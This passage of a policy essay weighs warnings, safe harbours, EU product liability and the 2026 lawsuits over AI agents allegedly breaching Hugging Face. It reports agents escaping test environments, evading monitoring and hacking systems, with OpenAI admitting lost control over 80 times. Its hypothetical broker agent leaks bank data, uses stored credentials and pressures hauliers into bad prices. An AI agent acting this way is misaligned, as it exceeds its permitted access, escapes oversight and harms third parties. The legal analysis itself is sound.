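A warning may also make the person who gives it less careful. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with advisers who had a conflict of interest. According to Cain's dissertation, 147 students either estimated the value of jars of coins or advised the estimators. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it from about three feet away for about ten seconds. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers had this conflict saw a note disclosing it in large bold type below the advice.

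The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The conflict added $3.68 to the advice, and disclosing it added another $4.00. The estimators discounted the advice too little. Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why disclosure raised the advice. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned, and they may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect the listener to apply. The same researchers tested both explanations in further experiments for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

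Vague warnings may have no effect. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read only that the source "may have been trying" to influence them, wording similar to the boilerplate in financial documents. Neither warning significantly affected the answers.

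Disclosure does not always backfire. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which it reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker object that the experiments often made it obvious that an adviser had lied. In one, if a listener chose to impose sanctions, any adviser who had given bad advice was certain to be punished. In real life, bad advice can be an honest mistake, and nobody can tell the mistake from a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the researchers who ran the experiment with sanctions acknowledged the same limitation.

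Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins and gave advisers a reputation to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

None of these experiments involved a firm that deploys an AI agent. Labelling the agent might still affect the manager who decides what it may do. For example, a manager who has told hauliers to check the temperatures may feel less need to pay for an automatic check. The later experiments suggest that this is less likely where mistakes are easy to see. Spoiled food is easy to notice, but a haulier may never know that an agent persuaded it to accept a bad price.

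### Safe harbours

A safe harbour for firms that report incidents can go further than a warning and leave the injured party with no claim at all. Suppose the broker's agent leaks a haulier's bank details, thieves take $40,000, and the broker reports the leak to a regulator. The haulier's position depends on what the law protects:

| Rule | What the haulier can do |
|---|---|
| Reporting is not an admission of fault | Sue, and use the report if it can get a copy |
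| Nobody may use the report in court | Sue, but with other evidence, such as the broker's logs |
| Nobody may sue the firm over an incident it reports | Nothing, so it bears the $40,000 |

The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is the weakest of these protections. Act legal compares it to EU data protection law, where reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Developers have reason to be unsure, because they must also provide an analysis of the root cause, including any failed safeguards, which could help a claimant build a case against them.

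Congress has given some cybersecurity reports more protection, but with many conditions. A 2015 law generally protected firms from liability only if they removed personal details and then shared the information through a particular Department of Homeland Security process. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents, but they can do so without giving up the right to keep legal advice confidential. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods point out in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that neither law encourages firms to share information with insurers or business partners.

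GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for AI incident reports, which would need precise wording. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the think tank IAPS's summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean liability for sharing the information or liability for the incident itself. The haulier could recover its $40,000 only if the protection is limited to liability for sharing the information.

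### Silence

A firm that does not disclose its AI agents can lose insurance protection. If an insurer reduces or refuses a freight broker's claim because of what the broker left out, the loss moves from the insurer to the broker, and then to the broker's victims if it cannot pay. Suppose the broker owes hauliers $1 million and has only $200,000. The hauliers, who hid nothing, recover a fifth of what they are owed.

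British motor insurance largely avoids this problem. The insurer generally has to pay an injured third party even if the driver misled it, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. An ordinary business liability policy gives a haulier no such protection. If lawmakers ever require insurance for agents, they could copy the motor rule, so that a firm that failed to disclose its agent would bear the penalty itself.

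A firm that stays silent can also lose its defence in court, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this much more likely for developers. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. Developers also remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from things they still control, such as updates.

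Suppose an agent plans a route under a bridge that is too low, and the crash injures the driver. The driver would normally find it very hard to prove the software was defective. Under the directive, a driver who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

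The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that the driver would still have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the crash, the driver only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. An order to disclose applies only to evidence the developer has, so a developer that keeps few records has less to hand over. It would also have less evidence to rebut a presumption, which should discourage developers from deliberately keeping few records.

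Developers cannot escape liability through warnings or contract terms. Courts consider labels and instructions when deciding what safety people could expect, but the directive's preamble says that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A contract cannot exclude or limit liability to the injured person. However, the court may reduce the damages if the injured person ignored a warning, such as a driver who ignored a height sign.

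The directive will do little for the freight broker's usual victims. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Losses from a bad contract aren't covered, and neither is damage to property or data that the owner uses exclusively for work, such as a haulier's truck. The broker didn't make the agent, so it is not normally liable unless it modified the agent substantially. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault claims against firms that use AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against these firms therefore still depend mostly on national law.

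### Lawsuits over the 2026 incidents

A firm that describes its failure in detail may give its opponents the evidence they need to sue. The first lawsuits over the agent incidents of 2026 partly support this, although no court has decided them yet.

Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents break out and hack somebody. The main federal hacking law requires proof that the access was intentional, which is hard to establish when an AI system acted by itself. Two lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach therefore rely on California law.

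Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit also alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. The suit uses California's computer crime law and a new section of the state's civil code, in effect since January 2026 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). Under that section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

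OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The new section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that the section doesn't help a nonprofit whose computers the agents never entered. But it could be very useful to a customer whose system the freight broker's agent entered, and it would apply whether or not the broker had disclosed anything.

Disclosures matter more in the second lawsuit, which California's attorney general filed on 16 November. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports that the state is seeking financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices under state consumer protection and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses OpenAI's own statements against it. It alleges that the company misled the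 public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. It cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also treats OpenAI's claim that it learned of the breach from Hugging Face as a sign of poor monitoring.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. But the claim of deception is about OpenAI's reassurances, and a company can't mislead anyone by accurately describing an incident. The complaint is therefore a stronger argument against exaggerating safety than against reporting failures.

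Hugging Face initially asked for disclosure and money instead of suing. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the full record of the agents' actions so that researchers could study it. That record would also be valuable evidence in any lawsuit.

### Investigations without a written report

Fear of lawsuits has already changed how American companies investigate ordinary data breaches. A company often calls a lawyer, who hires a cybersecurity firm to find out what happened. Attorney-client privilege may keep the firm's findings out of court if the firm is helping the lawyer give legal advice, and work-product protection may do so if it is helping the lawyer prepare for litigation.

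Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 people about this practice between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. All 23 breach lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Several lawyers were especially unlikely to ask for one when the client's security had been very poor, so the worst failures may be the least documented.

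Lawyers also tried to keep security recommendations out of writing. One explained that if an investigator recommended nine improvements and the client made only three, the list could help prove negligence after the next breach. Recommendations then reached the client's engineers by word of mouth, sometimes through a lawyer who misunderstood them. Without a document, the engineers found it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Insurers and regulators often received only a brief oral account.

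Companies cannot rely on keeping investigators' reports secret. Jenner & Block's *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider* reports that courts ordered companies to hand over investigators' materials in nine of the twelve cases since 2015 that Greenwald examined. Greenwald's article in The Circuit Rider notes that Experian, a credit bureau that kept its report confidential, had not given it to its incident response team or to the people fixing the problem. To protect the report, Experian had to withhold it from the employees who could have learned most from it.

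Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. They also found that most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so the lawyers may exaggerate the danger. Some law firms have a commercial reason to exaggerate it, since confidentiality puts them in charge of the investigation. The problem also seems smaller in countries with less litigation. Woods told The Stack that such extreme practices are much less prevalent in Britain.

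The study's findings are more encouraging for tests that firms run before anything goes wrong. Courts rarely let companies keep these tests confidential, but most interviewees thought this did little to discourage testing, because better security was worth more than the legal risk. This weakens the worry that deployers will avoid testing their agents in case the results come out in court. However, some lawyers did tone down the results, for example by removing red labels and "high-risk" warnings.

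### Protecting the report or the firm

The argument for protecting firms that report is that others can learn from their reports. If the broker fears that its account of the login will lose it a lawsuit, it may write nothing down, and other brokers may repeat the mistake. But the people an agent has harmed also have a strong claim because they did not choose the risk, and the possibility that they will sue gives firms a reason to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

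Full immunity for reported incidents would be bad policy, because a broker could report every leak the day it happened, leave its agent unchanged and let hauliers bear the losses. If Congress wants to remove the right to sue, it should provide another source of compensation, as it did for vaccines in 1986. The vaccine fund uses a tax on each dose to compensate people injured by certain vaccines, and the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Deployers could pay a similar levy on their agents, though the rate would be hard to set before anyone knows how often agents cause losses.

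It seems much better to protect the report without shielding the firm from liability. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a version of this for cybersecurity. Firms could keep evidence of their response to an incident out of court, even if they shared it with insurers, regulators or business partners. In return, they would have to publish standardised information about the incident that claimants could use. The protection would not extend to tests or records from before the incident, so a firm could not hide old logs by handing them to an investigator.

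They also suggest extending an American rule of evidence that stops claimants from using a later repair to prove that a firm was negligent. An engineer at the broker could then remove the agent's access to stored passwords on the day of the login without worrying that a claimant would cite the change as evidence of negligence.

For the freight broker, the public facts might be the time of the login, the credentials the agent used, what it could access and whether it took anything. The customer would receive these facts immediately and could use them in court. The broker's frank discussion of why its controls failed would stay out of court, but the regulator and the insurer could read it. The customer might still lose a good case if the only proof of carelessness was in that discussion. The law could let a court release the discussion when the customer has a substantial need for the evidence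 and cannot get it another way, as American courts already can with many documents that lawyers prepare for litigation. That exception would make the protection less certain, and the lawyers in the study stopped asking for reports largely because they could not predict what courts would do.

The protection should also depend on the firm reporting honestly and fixing what went wrong. IAPS proposes penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It also suggests removing developers' names from some damaging reports. That could help engineers elsewhere learn from a failure without embarrassing the firm, but the victim would still need to know whom to sue.
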